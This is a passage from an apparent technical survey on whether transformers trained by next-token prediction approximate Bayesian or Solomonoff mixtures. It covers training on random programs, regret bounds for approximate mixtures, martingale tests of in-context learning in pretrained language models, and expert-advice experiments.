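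Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the wider solution must eventually disappear as the data grow, unless, for example, regularisation or a limited training budget prevents it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) instead hypothesises that above a critical number of tasks, a network never switches to the list. The two views may apply to different networks. Cagnetta and Christensen's argument assumes a network expressive enough to store all the topics and trained well enough to find them, while a network of fixed size may run out of capacity.

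### Training on random programs

Training on sequences generated by random programs can cover a much wider class. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated such data with a simple programming language of seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They prove that training converges to a normalized mixture over programs with these limits, provided that data is unlimited and the network can represent and find the solution. Relaxing the limits on program length, running time and output brings the mixture closer to Solomonoff's.

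Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, drawing a universal language's programs from a non-uniform distribution still gives a universal mixture. In their language, a suitable distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

The trained networks had a lower loss than an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's mixture. The bound is the code length of a shortened version of the program that produced the sequence, and the networks did not see that program. The mixture's loss is also no higher than this bound, so a network with a loss below the bound isn't necessarily close to the mixture. The two losses can't be compared directly because the mixture's exact loss is uncomputable.

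In a separate experiment, the data came from binary sources that depend on a variable number of recent symbols, for which context tree weighting is the exact mixture. The largest transformer matched context tree weighting's total regret over 256 symbols. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, did better. Context tree weighting has a guarantee at every length, but this guarantee did not carry over to the transformers on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

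The later paper *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also uses random programs, but these print a complete object and halt, which suits finite data better than generating endless sequences does. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues review this line of research and argue that next-token training on diverse tasks teaches a network to compress data by inferring the process behind it.

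### What a loss gap does to a bound

A network whose loss is close to a mixture's keeps the mixture's bound, plus the gap, only if the bound and the gap apply to the same sources. On hidden encodings, the better eight-layer model's loss averaged 8.5 bits above the mixture's. Not knowing the encoding and imperfect training therefore together add at most 27.95 + 8.5, or about 36.5 bits, to the model's loss on average. The added loss could still be much larger on a few of the encodings.

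Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how large the loss on one source can be. Let η be the network's average extra loss in bits over sequences from the mixture. For a source with prior weight w, the total regret is at most

1.58 · (log₂ (1/w) + η/w) bits.

With w = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the bound is 95 bits, although the exact mixture's regret is at most 10.

Li and Teng show that the term η/w is unavoidable up to a constant factor. Suppose a deterministic binary source starts with a string to which the mixture gives probability 0.001. A predictor could copy the mixture except on the 50 symbols after this string, where it forecasts 50–50. Its average loss would rise by at most 0.05 bits, because the string is rare. But on that source it would lose 50 bits over those symbols, while the exact mixture might lose almost nothing.

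For the universal mixture, the weight is about 2^(−K), so the term grows to about η · 2^K. With η = 0.001 bits and a 100-bit program, the term exceeds 10²⁷ bits, which makes the guarantee worthless. Changing the universal machine is also riskier for an approximation than for the exact mixture. A 100-bit interpreter adds at most about 100 bits to the exact mixture's bound, but for a network that only approximates the mixture, it multiplies η by 4¹⁰⁰ in Li and Teng's bound on the average error.

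The guarantee for a rare kind of task improves as its share of the training data grows. For a group of sources with share λ, Li and Teng bound the average extra regret, compared with a mixture over that group alone, by 1.58 · (log₂ (1/λ) + η/λ) bits. If λ is 0.1 and η is 0.05, the bound is 6 bits. If η were instead the 8.5 bits that Feder and Urbanke measured on hidden encodings, the bound would be 140 bits. Li and Teng suggest targeted sampling or synthetic data for rare but important tasks.

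### Tests on pretrained language models

Nobody knows the family and prior behind a pretrained language model. Feder and Urbanke add that if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class, there is no exact mixture for the model to approximate. A test must therefore check for properties shared by every Bayesian mixture in some broad category.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used one such property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective*. It applies to *exchangeable* data, such as coin flips, for which the order carries no information. Under an exchangeable mixture, imagining one more flip cannot change the forecast on average. For the coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, the forecast after a single 1 is 0.68. A second 1 would raise it to 0.765, and a 0 would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to

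0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in language models, as Feder and Urbanke report.

A violation rules out every mixture of independent coins, whatever its class or prior weights, but it does not rule out a mixture that includes sources in which order matters, which are common in ordinary text. Meeting the condition also does little to identify the class, since Laplace's rule and the two-coin mixture both satisfy it.

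A predictor can also violate the condition and still have a small regret. Suppose it alternates between Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule from one flip to the next. After a single 1, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 0.667, but the predictor's forecasts for the flip after that average 0.722. Its expected regret at each flip is that of the rule it uses there, so over 100 flips of a fair coin, its total is at most the sum of the two rules' totals, or about 5.2 bits.

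An experimenter can learn more about the class from coin flips in a prompt by reading the model's probabilities after different counts. After a single 1, the two-coin mixture and Laplace's rule are hard to distinguish because they give another 1 probabilities of 0.68 and 0.667. After five 1s in a row, they give 0.799 and 0.857, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives 0.917. This test covers only prompts that look like coin flips, so it can't show how many translation tasks or styles of argument the class includes.

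The way loss falls as the number of examples grows is also evidence. With independent examples, an exponential fall suggests a finite class, and a fall proportional to 1/n suggests a smooth family. After ten flips of the 0.8 coin, the regret on the next flip is 0.0145 bits for the two-coin mixture and 0.051 bits for a uniform prior. The loss on a single flip has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, so it takes about 1,900 sequences for this difference to be twice its standard error. Feder and Urbanke avoid most of this noise by comparing each forecast with the true next-token probabilities, which is possible only when the source is known. On natural tasks, the unavoidable loss is unknown, and subtracting the wrong amount can change the apparent shape of the curve.

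A prompt can also specify a finite class. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave predictors the advice of several experts and then the correct answer in each round. For this problem, the weighted majority algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor each time the expert is correct. If the factor is four, the weights are the posterior weights for experts who are right 80% of the time. A small transformer trained for such problems had lower regret than two prompted language models, Qwen-3-14B and DeepSeek-V3. The language models used a written note to carry information between rounds, so their higher regret may come from poor notes as well as poor weighting of the experts.
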